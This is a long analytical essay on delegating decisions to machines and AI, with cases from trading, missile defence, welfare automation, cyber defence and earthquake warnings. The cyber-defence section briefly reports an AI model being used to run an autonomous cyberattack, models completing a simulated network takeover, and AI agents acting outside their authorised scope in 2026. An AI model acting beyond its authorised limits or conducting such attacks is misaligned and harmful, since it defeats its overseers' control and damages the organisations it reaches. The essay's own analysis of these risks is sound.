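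Trading software has failed badly, but regulators have not responded by putting a person back into every trade. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest share dealers in the United States, switched on faulty software that flooded the market with unintended orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Regulators already required brokers to set automatic limits on their orders, and they fined Knight because its limits were inadequate.

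Like the trading itself, the safeguards are automatic because people can't make decisions quickly enough. During the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, much of it within minutes. Prices began to recover after an exchange's computers paused trading in a major share-index future for five seconds.

### The same industry is wary of newer AI

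Financial firms have been much slower to give authority to AI agents. In October 2026, Britain's financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published a survey answered by 196 firms, 105 of them in full. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the full respondents had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, meaning agents that can start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

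The 2% figure understates how much these firms have delegated. About 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, which is a limited form of delegation, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Some of the 22% also had the other kinds.

Other surveys give much higher figures, probably because they define autonomy differently. Banking Dive cites a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, which found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, or about 58% of all financial firms. This is not very far from the British figure of 46% if autonomy includes acting within preset rules, but the two results clearly conflict if it means broad autonomy.

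It is also hard to tell how quickly the use of fully autonomous AI is changing. The Bank's 2024 survey found that 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. The 2026 figure is also 2%, but it is a share of firms rather than uses, so the match doesn't show that nothing has changed. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the latest results describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

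Asset managers seem similarly cautious. In *Where AI risks meet* (2026), a speech given in Frankfurt in October, European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde cited a survey in which 5% of asset managers gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades, The Brussels Times reported. Some of that 5% may cover only recommendations, so the share that lets AI trade could be lower. Lagarde accepted that the 5% may rise, according to ECO's *Lagarde quer cooperação global para travar riscos da inteligência artificial* (2026).

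A firm that lets an algorithm make millions of trades can still have good reasons to distrust an AI agent. Cautious risk departments may delay the use of AI, according to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), which covers meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025. These departments have traditionally approved a model by working out how its inputs lead to its outputs, but several participants thought this would become unworkable as agents spread. Firms also know much less about the systems they buy than about those they build. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 77% of firms surveyed relied on deep technical understanding of their own systems, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers.

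Liability is another reason some fields wait to delegate. In October 2026, four British regulators said that an AI agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it, according to The Legal 500. A bank that lets an agent approve loans is therefore still responsible for decisions that its risk staff may be unable to explain.

In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, accepted that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but warned that this could change quickly. She thought it unrealistic to expect a person to supervise every action an agent takes, and raised the possibility of "kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. She worries that many agents might react to the same event in the same way and make a crisis worse. The Bank's Financial Policy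 Committee examined the same danger in November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Good feedback within a firm does little to prevent this, because the firm's accounts show its own losses but not the wider damage caused when many firms sell at once.

### Missile defence: little time and no second chance

Missile defence, like trading, leaves little time to decide, and a crew may have a minute or less to respond. But it has few of the other features that favour delegation in trading. Real attacks are rare, so crews learn little from experience, and nobody can undo a mistaken launch.

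Aegis, the combat system on many US Navy warships, links radar, computers and missiles. Commanders can leave each firing decision to the crew or, in the most automatic mode, give the system authority at the veto level, where it fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless someone stops it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons permits such supervised systems to defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The stated reason is lack of time, and the directive doesn't rely on crews having poor judgement.

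Serious human error does not always lead to delegation. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the plane as climbing, while crew members under great stress reported that it was descending towards the ship. The Navy responded by funding research into better displays and training for decisions under stress, and captains kept their authority to fire. Aegis might not have done better alone, since it tracked the plane's altitude but could not by itself tell an airliner from a fighter.

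Patriot, the US Army's land-based missile defence, failed in the opposite way during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In late March, a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile heading towards the battery. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, the system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet as a ballistic missile, and another Patriot unit shot it down, killing the pilot.

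The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but most of what flew over Iraq was friendly. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Board estimated that the some 60 Patriot units deployed had potentially millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Even a very low error rate could therefore lead to deaths.

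A setting can be right for one war and wrong for the next because the share of alarms that are real can change even when the action threshold doesn't. Suppose a missed missile would kill 20 soldiers and a mistaken launch would kill two airmen. The crew should then fire only if the chance that an alarm is real exceeds 2 / 22, or about 9%. During a heavy missile attack, 90% of alarms might be real, so the crew should fire. Over Iraq, with equally accurate equipment, perhaps 2% would be real, so the crew should hold fire.

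Machine errors led the Board to recommend that the Army delegate less and give operators more involvement and control. The Navy did not respond to a grave human error by delegating more. Both services kept their automatic modes because incoming missiles still leave very little time.

### Automating to save money

Governments have also automated decisions that meet hardly any of the six conditions. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Their benefits depended on their income each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave their yearly income. In many cases, the scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as each fortnight's income.

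Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for 13 fortnights. She correctly reported that she was earning nothing. Averaging her earnings over the whole year assigned her an income of A$1,000 in each of those fortnights, which produced a debt she didn't owe. She then had to disprove it, possibly with payslips from several years earlier.

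Australia's Robodebt scheme automated checks for welfare overpayments, although no emergency required quick decisions. Officers had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year, and at its height the scheme sent out about that many letters a week. Ministers expected it to save well over A$1 billion. In 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. According to the royal commission that investigated it, the scheme cost more than it saved.

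The action threshold also helps explain this case, because it depends on whose costs are counted. Suppose a mistaken debt notice costs the agency A$10 and the recipient A$3,000, while failing to recover a real overpayment costs the agency A$2,000. If the agency counts only its own costs, it will send a notice whenever the chance of a real debt is above 0.5%. That is the same threshold as for isolating the office computer, but here it is low only because the agency ignores the recipient's costs. Counting them would raise it to 60%.

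The Dutch childcare benefits scandal followed a similar pattern, although people made more of the decisions. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded that they repay years of benefits over small mistakes. From 2013, it selected claims for checking with a self-learning model whose inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed these claims without knowing why the model had picked them. Much of the cruelty came from officials and courts, who insisted on full repayment, but the model influenced which families faced them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

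Human failure did play some part in the Dutch case. In 2013, news that a gang had exploited the benefits system caused an outcry, and politicians demanded a tougher approach to fraud. But that doesn't explain why mistakes fell so heavily on people who could hardly resist. Unlike a bank customer, who can switch banks, a benefits claimant has only one government to deal with and may not be able to afford a lawyer.

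Saving money therefore explains Robodebt better than any of the six conditions does, and the claimants' weakness helps explain why the scheme lasted so long. Scandals are a biased sample, because many agencies have probably automated routine payments to save money without harming anyone, and hardly anyone has heard of them.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government explicitly cited human wrongdoing as its reason for turning to AI. In September 2025, the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI avatar, as the minister in charge of public procurement. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reports that he originally promised Diella would manage and award all public tenders. His argument was about human self-interest. According to El País's *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026), he has repeatedly called Albania "a country of cousins", and he argued that technology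 has no friends and doesn't fear reprisals.

Rama also insisted that he was not delegating final decisions to Diella, and there is little sign that it has made any. A year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network found Diella's role in tenders still unclear, according to El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and staff had only just finished drafting its technical specifications. The government never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition has taken that question to the Constitutional Court. In November 2026, Diella presented a plan for centralised procurement in a video message, 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reported.

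Prosecutors accuse managers at the state agency that built and runs Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group. They have charged the agency's director, among others. El País (Uruguay) reports no evidence so far that anyone used Diella itself for wrongdoing. But the case exposes a weakness in Rama's argument, because people with relatives to favor still choose the software's rules and data.

Rama had another motive. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and the EU wants it to reduce corruption first. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* describes the appointment as a shortcut that avoids harder reforms. So far, human failure in Albania has done much more to justify announcing a handover than to bring one about.

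### How long the delay could last

Albania's delay fits the argument of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity did. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish progress in AI methods from its adoption, which can go only as fast as people, organisations and laws can change. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes could be dangerous, and they point out that many systems that make consequential predictions about people still use decades-old statistical techniques.

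Governments may be slower than companies. In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector. Agencies have old computer systems, slow procurement and trouble hiring specialists. Vaintrob sees the delay as a risk rather than a safeguard, because a government that falls too far behind may be unable to cope with problems that AI creates, and may then adopt it in a hurry.

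The British survey only partly supports the slow view. Agents have spread fast, since four in five full respondents already had them and few firms of any kind were using them three years earlier. Firms have been much slower to give agents wide authority, but the FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

Competition can lead a field to delegate sooner, because a faster rival puts pressure on everyone else to keep up. Once some trading firms used software that reacted in milliseconds, human traders at other firms were too slow to compete with it. Public bodies can face the same pressure from an enemy, as navies did from fast missiles.

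A crisis can quickly remove political objections, but it can't supply a working system. After Überlingen, ICAO could give TCAS priority because airliners already carried it, whereas Rama's government had a reason to act but no finished system. A crisis is therefore most likely to bring quick delegation where a machine already advises people, because the institution then only has to change a rule.

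## Cyber defence: when waiting for a person is the error

In most large companies, software watches the network for intruders and raises an alarm, and an analyst decides whether the alarm is real and what to do about it. The company can often hand that decision to the software it already has by changing a setting. When thieves stole 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target in 2013, its software had such a setting, but the security team had reportedly turned it off.

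### How an intrusion unfolds

Attackers usually get into a network by exploiting a software flaw, using a stolen password or tricking an employee. They then move from the first machine to others, looking for administrators' passwords and valuable data. Finally, they copy the data, or encrypt it and demand a ransom for the key.

Defenders make four kinds of decision. Triage means working out which alarms deserve attention. Containment means cutting off a device, account or connection to stop an intrusion spreading. Patching means installing corrected software to close a flaw, ideally before anyone exploits it. Recovery means rebuilding damaged systems and choosing when to reconnect them. The table shows the usual pattern of automation, though it varies between companies.

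| Decision | Usual authority in practice |
|---|---|
| Blocking malware that the software recognises | The system acts alone |
| Triage | The system ranks the alarms, and a person judges those near the top |
| Cutting off one laptop or user account | The system acts alone in some companies and needs approval in others |
| Cutting off an important server | The system acts once a person approves |
| Patching office computers | The system acts unless someone postpones it |
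| Patching an important server | A person decides, usually after testing |
| Recovery | A person decides, with advice from software |

Automated defences have less authority to act alone when the action is more disruptive. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) describes automatic defence as already routine, but says that preset rules and human oversight tightly constrain most real systems, especially in power grids and other critical infrastructure. In *The Intent Architect* (2026), a prize-winning AFCEA essay, the technology journalist David Geer complains that most security teams still need a person's approval to isolate a compromised server.

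Companies may delegate more of triage to software than they realise. If the software raises 10,000 alarms a day and analysts have time to examine only 200, it in effect dismisses the other 9,800 by ranking them lower.

### Target's unanswered alarms

In September 2013, Target passed the card industry's security assessment. Around that time, thieves emailed malware to Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania that could log in to Target's network to send bills and manage projects. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the breach using press reports and expert analyses, because Target had not yet finished its own investigation. Fazio reportedly relied on a free anti-malware program that didn't scan in real time, and the thieves obtained its login.

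The attackers entered Target's network on 12 November. Over the next two weeks, they tested their software on a few tills, and by 30 November they had infected most of Target's tills. The software copied each customer's card details from the till's memory while they were briefly unencrypted.

On 30 November, the thieves installed a second program on one of Target's servers to get the data out, and a detection system made by the security company FireEye raised an urgent alarm. It raised more alarms when they installed new versions on 2 and 3 December. The alarms had the unhelpful name "malware.binary", but FireEye's system had also identified the addresses of the outside servers that would receive the data. Target's antivirus software, made by Symantec, had flagged suspicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November.

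The thieves began sending out card data on 2 December. Over two weeks, they took 11 gigabytes, sending it between 10 in the morning and 6 in the evening, presumably to hide it among normal daytime traffic. Target's executives testified that they knew nothing of the breach until the Department of Justice contacted them on 12 December. A week later, the company confirmed the theft of about 40 million card numbers, and in January it added that the thieves had also taken names, addresses and other details of up to 70 million customers.

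FireEye's system could have deleted the malware automatically. According to Businessweek's investigation, which ATM Marketplace excerpted, two people who audited the system after the breach said that Target's security team had turned that function off. Outside experts told reporters that most of FireEye's customers did the same, because the function sometimes flagged legitimate data as malware and could halt a company's email. Target's team had weighed frequent, minor disruptions against a rare, serious breach, and it probably underestimated the danger of the breach.

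It is unclear what kind of human failure this was. The committee's staff concluded that Target had failed to respond to the alarms. Target said that its team had looked at the activity and decided that it didn't need immediate follow-up, which would make the failure a wrong prediction. The committee's staff accepted that analysts might have taken the warning for a false alarm if the system produced many of them. Thieves also breached Neiman Marcus, another American retailer, in 2013. They set off almost 60,000 alarms, which staff dismissed as false.

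The first FireEye alarm came before any card data had left the network, as The Daily Dot pointed out, and Target had about two days to act on it. An analyst who took all afternoon would have been quick enough, so speed had little to do with the failure. Automatic deletion would have helped because it works the same way however many false alarms have come before.

But deleting the program on the server might not have saved Target on its own, because the thieves would still have had their access and their software on the tills, and they had already shown that they could install new versions. The committee's staff analysed the breach as a "kill chain", a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin in which an attacker must complete seven steps, so blocking any one of them stops the attack. If a defender had an independent 30% chance of blocking each step, only about 8% of attacks (0.7^7)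 would succeed. At Target, the chances weren't independent, because the same team failed to act on warnings at several steps.

### What counts as human error in a breach

People play some part in most breaches. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches and finds a "human element" in 62% of them, up from 60% a year earlier. This figure does not measure how many breaches a machine would have prevented.

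Verizon's 2025 breakdown, which DomainTools reproduces, attributes 32% of breaches to abuse of login details, 23% to manipulation such as fraudulent emails, 14% to errors and 7% to people interacting with malware. The categories overlap, so their sum exceeds the total. Verizon has excluded malicious insiders since its 2024 edition (SANS Institute, 2024). The remaining categories mostly describe how attackers use ordinary employees to get in. None obviously covers an analyst who dismisses an alarm or an administrator who installs a patch late. Target's breach would count because of the contractor's stolen login, whether or not anyone had ignored an alarm.

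The 62% is therefore weak evidence for taking decisions away from defenders. Verizon's figures on patching are better evidence, because they measure what defenders do. Attackers now most often get in by exploiting a software flaw, which they did in 31% of breaches, while abuse of login details as the way in has fallen to 13%. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Center for Internet Security, 2026) reports that stolen logins still play a part at some stage of 39% of breaches. The American government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in their systems, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to complete a fix rose from 32 days to 43.

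Carelessness explains only part of that delay. The median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix than a year earlier, and CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that the researchers blame the rise in exploitation more on the growing backlog than on attackers' use of AI. An administrator may also have a good reason to wait, since a patch can break the system it is meant to protect.

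Misconfigurations take even longer to fix. Verizon examined outside suppliers' cloud accounts and found that only 23% of the suppliers had fully fixed missing or badly secured multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months to fall by half. These problems are not hard to find, and a machine could correct many of them in seconds, but someone has to accept that a correction may lock out a supplier or stop a program that depended on the old setting.

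Automating defence does least to prevent people from being deceived. In Verizon's data on simulated attacks, people fell for phone calls and text messages at a median rate 40% higher than for emails. Giving a machine authority over containment won't stop an accounts clerk from reading a code to a caller who claims to be from the IT desk, but it can shorten the time the caller has to use the code.

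### How little time is left

Long before modern AI, some attacks were too fast for people to stop. In January 2003, a worm called Slammer infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes, doubling in number every 8.5 seconds at first. No analyst could have approved a response in time, but Microsoft had published a patch six months earlier, and administrators who had installed it before the attack were safe.

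Slammer did little except copy itself. Intrusions that require judgement have been slower because skilled people had to direct them. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that criminals in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another, and 51 seconds in the fastest case. These are a vendor's figures from its own cases, but they suggest that a person who needs 20 minutes to approve containment would be in time to stop the average intruder but too late for the fastest.

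AI could bring that speed to attacks that used to need experts. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack that Anthropic detected in September 2025 as the first documented autonomous cyberattack. The attackers used Anthropic's model Claude to direct freely available hacking tools with little human involvement. Claude broke into several networks at once, despite flaws in its reasoning.

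The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how far models can get on their own in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. According to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the test on average, or about 11 steps. The latest models in the institute's results, published in May 2026, can complete all 32 on the same budget. The simulation shows what models can do when they attack, but it is weaker evidence of how often they would succeed against a company whose defences react.

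The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, is most concerned about patching. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and often gives it up to 90 days to write a patch. Publishing the patch protects everyone who installs it, but attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Turning that knowledge into a working attack used to take long enough for defenders to install the patch. In a formal warning, the ESRB (2026) says that AI has cut this work from days or weeks to minutes or hours, so the time between the first use of a flaw and its widespread, fully automated exploitation could fall from weeks to hours.

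If that happens, patching somewhat faster won't be enough. Suppose attackers begin exploiting a flaw everywhere 12 hours after the patch appears. A company that takes the median 43 days to install it is exposed for 42 and a half days. Cutting the delay to a week would still leave the company exposed for six and a half days. It would have to install the patch within those 12 hours or rely on containing any intruders.

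The board's evidence is limited. It says that models are "reportedly" capable of this speed and acknowledges that data on their real-world use are scarce. It expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but because of the near-term danger it raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March 2026 to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The European Central Bank told the banks it supervises to fix flaws faster and submit plans by 31 October, Cyprus Mail's *CBC urges stronger cyber resilience amid AI risks* (2026) reports.

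### Containing an intruder automatically

Several widely used products can already contain an intruder without waiting for a person. Microsoft's Defender can isolate a device or disable a user's account when several signals together point to an attack in progress, and staff can undo the action afterwards. Darktrace, a British company, sells software that learns a network's normal activity and blocks connections that depart from it. Customers can require human confirmation, let the software act alone, or let it act alone only at night and at weekends.

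The last option suits a company whose analysts can approve an action within minutes during the day but not at night.

Evidence that these products work well comes mostly from the companies that sell them. For example, Microsoft has claimed that Defender stops ransomware attacks in three minutes on average. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how often the system was right to act. A buyer would also need to know how many laptops it isolates by mistake for each real intruder, and how much harm those mistakes do. A vendor can't easily estimate the harm, because it depends on whether the laptop belongs to a trainee or to a surgeon in the middle of an operation.

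More adaptive systems are less ready. Dotterrer and colleagues explain that researchers train most autonomous defenders on simulated networks through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. These agents are good at quick tactical choices, such as which machine to contain or which firewall rule to change, but they struggle on networks that differ from the ones they trained on. Dotterrer and colleagues also point out that one person can launch an automated attack with very little equipment, whereas an organisation has to test an automated defence and make it work with its other systems.

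### Machines that write patches

The best public test of automatic patching is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA ran a similar contest in 2016, in which teams built systems that found, exploited and patched flaws without human help. Dotterrer and colleagues write that those systems performed well under the contest's rules but handled only preset file formats and types of flaw, and didn't transfer to ordinary software.

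The new challenge used real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. In the final, whose results DARPA announced in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that combined language models with older methods of analysing code. Each system had to find the flaws, show that they could be triggered, and patch them, again with no human help. The patches could not break the programs' normal functions.

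According to DARPA, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three quarters of the total, and patched 43. On average, they took 45 minutes to submit a patch and cost about $152 per task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. Team Atlanta, led by researchers at Georgia Tech, won.

These results are impressive, but the AFCEA essay overstates them when it describes the systems as mathematically proving their patches correct. The contest judged patches by testing them, and a patch can pass every test and still be wrong in a situation the tests don't cover.

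Writing patches faster would also do little to shorten the 43-day delay in Verizon's data. The American government adds a flaw to its list only when there is a clear way to fix it, usually a patch the software's maker has already published. Most of the delay comes after that, while organisations test the patch, wait for a convenient time and install it. An AI that can write a patch in 45 minutes would make a large difference only if organisations also let it install the patch, or at least do most of the testing.

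### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a small update to CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, showed the danger of installing changes automatically. The update was meant to help Falcon recognise a new kind of attack, but it made Falcon try to read a 21st piece of data when the program had supplied only 20. Because Falcon runs in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, and many machines crashed again at every restart.

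CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some banks and broadcasters couldn't work normally. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

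People at CrowdStrike wrote the faulty code, and an automatic checker passed the update because the checker was faulty too. No AI chose to shut the machines down, and no attacker was involved. Many customers had delegated more than they knew. Customers could delay new versions of Falcon, but not the small updates that defined what it should detect. CrowdStrike had designed those updates to reach everyone quickly because attackers move quickly.

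Automation can therefore move human error to a supplier instead of removing it. An administrator who installed a bad patch might previously have broken one company's computers, but here a single supplier's mistake broke computers in thousands of organisations on the same morning. A supplier that makes fewer mistakes than its customers would could still do more damage, because each mistake can hit every customer at once and leave none of them with an unaffected system to fall back on.

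CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages and given customers more control over when they receive them. If it had sent the faulty update to 1% of machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But staging a release this way leaves the other 99% without the update's protection for that hour. That trade-off is good if attackers need days to exploit a flaw, still reasonable if they need several hours, and bad if they need only minutes.

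### The dispute over human approval

People who want machines to act alone argue that getting a person's approval now takes longer than the attack. In the AFCEA essay, Geer imagines an intruder who uses AI to enter a company through a flaw in a supplier's service. The defensive software detects the intrusion, alerts an overworked analyst and waits. She gets to the alert 20 minutes later, after the data has gone. Geer gives no source for the 20 minutes, but CrowdStrike's figures suggest that some real intrusions are that fast. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026), an opinion article, also calls for defensive agents that react faster than any human. It notes that Anthropic used AI to detect and stop the 2025 campaign, but only after the attackers had got ahead.

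Geer also argues that machines should handle the roughly 90% of threats that follow known patterns, so that analysts have the energy to study the rest. People who have to approve everything soon stop looking closely, and the breaches at Target and Neiman Marcus are evidence of this.

He proposes that a person set the goal in advance. In his example, the company tells its system to keep core services running 99.9% of the time and to isolate instantly any machine where an intruder seems to be spreading. These instructions can conflict. A target of 99.9% allows less than nine hours of downtime a year, so wrongly isolating one core server for a working day would use up nearly all of it. A person therefore also needs to decide in advance which instruction takes priority when a core server shows signs of an intruder.

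Geer would let people check the system by reading a one-sentence summary, such as a notice that it isolated a server with 98% confidence. The same system writes that summary, so glancing at it counts as deference rather than an independent check. That may be good enough for a laptop that staff can reconnect in five minutes.

Opponents of full automation worry first about wrongful shutdowns. According to the ESRB, a bank can either give attackers more time inside its systems or allow an immediate automatic response that may interrupt its services. The interruption can be the larger harm. In May 2021, ransomware hit the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the American east coast. Staff had no evidence that it had reached the pipeline's controls, but within about an hour they shut the pipeline down as a precaution. It stayed shut for five days, and drivers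 emptied petrol stations across several states. People made that decision, and perhaps they were right, but few companies would want software to make such a decision on suspicion alone.

An attacker can also turn an automatic defence against its owner. In a simple case, if a system locks an account after five wrong passwords, a stranger can lock out the finance director by typing five wrong ones. Geer himself warns that attackers may generate false traffic to distract or fool a defensive AI. The action threshold assumes that the defender can estimate from experience the chance that an alarm is real, but an opponent who can produce false alarms at will can suddenly change that chance.

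Limits on what the system can do alone reduce the danger, but they can also delay its response to a real attack. Suppose a hospital lets its system isolate ten devices an hour without approval. An intruder who faked signs of infection on 300 devices could then disable only ten before a person had to check. But if the infection were real and spread as fast as Slammer, the hospital might lose the other 290 while the system waited for approval.

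Yazdinejad and colleagues add that an automatic response can harm people outside the organisation. In their example, an electrical substation's defensive system detects what look like malicious commands and, within milliseconds, isolates part of the network and blocks outside traffic. The blocked traffic may belong to a neighbouring grid in another country, whose operators learn of the decision only when their connection fails. International rules on conduct in cyberspace depend largely on what a state intended, but in this case no official intended anything when the system acted. Yazdinejad and colleagues think responsibility has to move to the people who designed the system and set its limits. They would require clear boundaries on what it may do alone, preset points at which it must call a person, records that investigators can audit, and agreements with neighbours.

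The substation is an invented example, and the paper says that today's operators would generally confine such a system to network traffic and require a person's authorisation before it could touch the physical switches or the equipment that protects power lines. Operators have therefore already settled part of the dispute by setting different levels of authority for different actions.

AI agents from several laboratories acted outside their authorised scope in 2026, so a company can't rely on instructions alone to keep an agent within its limits. A defensive agent would be especially dangerous if it overstepped, because it needs the power to disable accounts and disconnect machines, a power many attackers also want. The company would have to enforce the limits through controls the agent can't change, such as an account that lacks permission to shut down a payment server.

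Dependence on a supplier creates another risk. In June 2026, an American export-control order led the provider of two advanced models to suspend access to them. Lagarde said in Frankfurt that this cut Europe off abruptly, according to The Brussels Times. Access to one model returned weeks later, but only organisations vetted by the American government could use the other. A bank that had replaced its night-shift analysts with such a model would have had to find people at short notice.

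### Which decisions are ready

The decision to contain a single laptop or user account meets nearly all the conditions for early delegation to AI. An intruder may leave only minutes or seconds to act, and a large company faces enough alarms to learn within days how often its system is wrong. Staff can reverse a mistake quickly, nobody inside the company wants the intruder to stay, and a false alarm mostly harms the company. Attackers push companies to automate, as competitors do in trading. Companies are already handing this decision to machines, mainly because of speed.

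Patching office computers is a similar case, provided that updates go out in stages and staff can reverse them. Human failure is a larger part of the reason to hand over this decision, since organisations leave known flaws open for weeks when they could have closed them. Important servers will probably follow more slowly, because a bad patch can stop a whole business, and the people who run the server answer for an outage more directly than for a breach that may never happen. If attackers begin to exploit new flaws within hours, waiting will become riskier, and companies may accept more outages so that they can patch overnight.

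Cutting off a hospital's network, a payment system or part of a power grid meets only one of the conditions, that a person has too little time to decide. Such emergencies are rare, so there are few past cases to test a machine on, and the shutdown can injure people or spread to other organisations. Operators could still authorise a few narrow responses in advance, as they do when they let a system block traffic but forbid it to open a switch.

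The case for early delegation is weakest in recovery. Once the intruder is contained, the company usually has hours or days to think, and its choices are often about priorities, such as whether to restore the payroll or the customer website first, whether to pay a ransom, and how sure it should be that the intruder has gone before it reconnects its systems. Software can estimate how long each option would take, but the directors will have to defend the choice to customers, regulators and perhaps a court.

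## Disaster warnings, emergency calls and evacuation orders

The time available for emergency decisions ranges from seconds to days. An earthquake alert has to go out almost at once, a dispatcher has a minute or two to realise that a caller is describing a cardiac arrest, and a coastal county may have three days to decide whether to evacuate before a hurricane. Computers already issue earthquake alerts, while people still order evacuations. This is what we would expect if lack of time were the main reason to hand over a decision, as it seems to be in cyber defence. But people also still make some decisions on which a machine has outperformed them in careful tests.

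### Earthquake alerts and braking trains

Nobody can reliably predict earthquakes, so a warning system can start work only after one has begun. An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave through the ground. P-waves travel at about 6 km a second and usually do little damage. S-waves shake the ground much harder but travel at only about 3.5 km a second. Seismometers near the source pick up the P-waves, and a computer uses the first few seconds of data to estimate where the earthquake is and how large it will be. It then alerts places that the S-waves haven't reached yet. The warning time in seconds, for a place a given number of kilometres away, is roughly

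warning time = (distance ÷ 3.5) − time taken to issue the alert

On 9 December 2024, a magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck about 63 km east of Carson City, Nevada. ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey (USGS) warning system for the West Coast, issued its first message 16.3 seconds after the earthquake began, according to the ShakeAlert summary of the event. The first estimate had the right magnitude and a location only 5 km off. By then, the S-waves had travelled about 57 km. Not counting the time phone networks needed to deliver the message, Carson City had less than two seconds of warning, and a town 150 km from the epicentre had about 27 seconds. If a person had spent ten seconds checking the alert before it went out, nobody within 92 km of the epicentre would have had any warning.

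Ten seconds' warning of an earthquake is enough for a person to get under a table or for a machine to act. Japanese railways were using seismometers to brake bullet trains automatically well before the country's meteorological agency began issuing public earthquake warnings in 2007. During the great earthquake of March 2011, automatic brakes slowed the bullet trains in the north-east, and no train carrying passengers derailed. The brakes can't help much when a train is very close to the source. In 2004, a bullet train derailed in Niigata because the strong shaking reached it before it could slow down.

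A derailment at full speed could kill hundreds of passengers, while a needless stop only delays them, so it makes sense for trains to brake even when the chance of a dangerous earthquake is very low. Japan has tolerated false alarms for this reason. In August 2013, noise from a seabed instrument led the Japan Meteorological Agency to warn of a magnitude 7.8 earthquake near Nara. Trains stopped, but the expected shaking never came. The agency apologised and worked on its software, but kept the warnings automatic.

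### The false alert in Nevada

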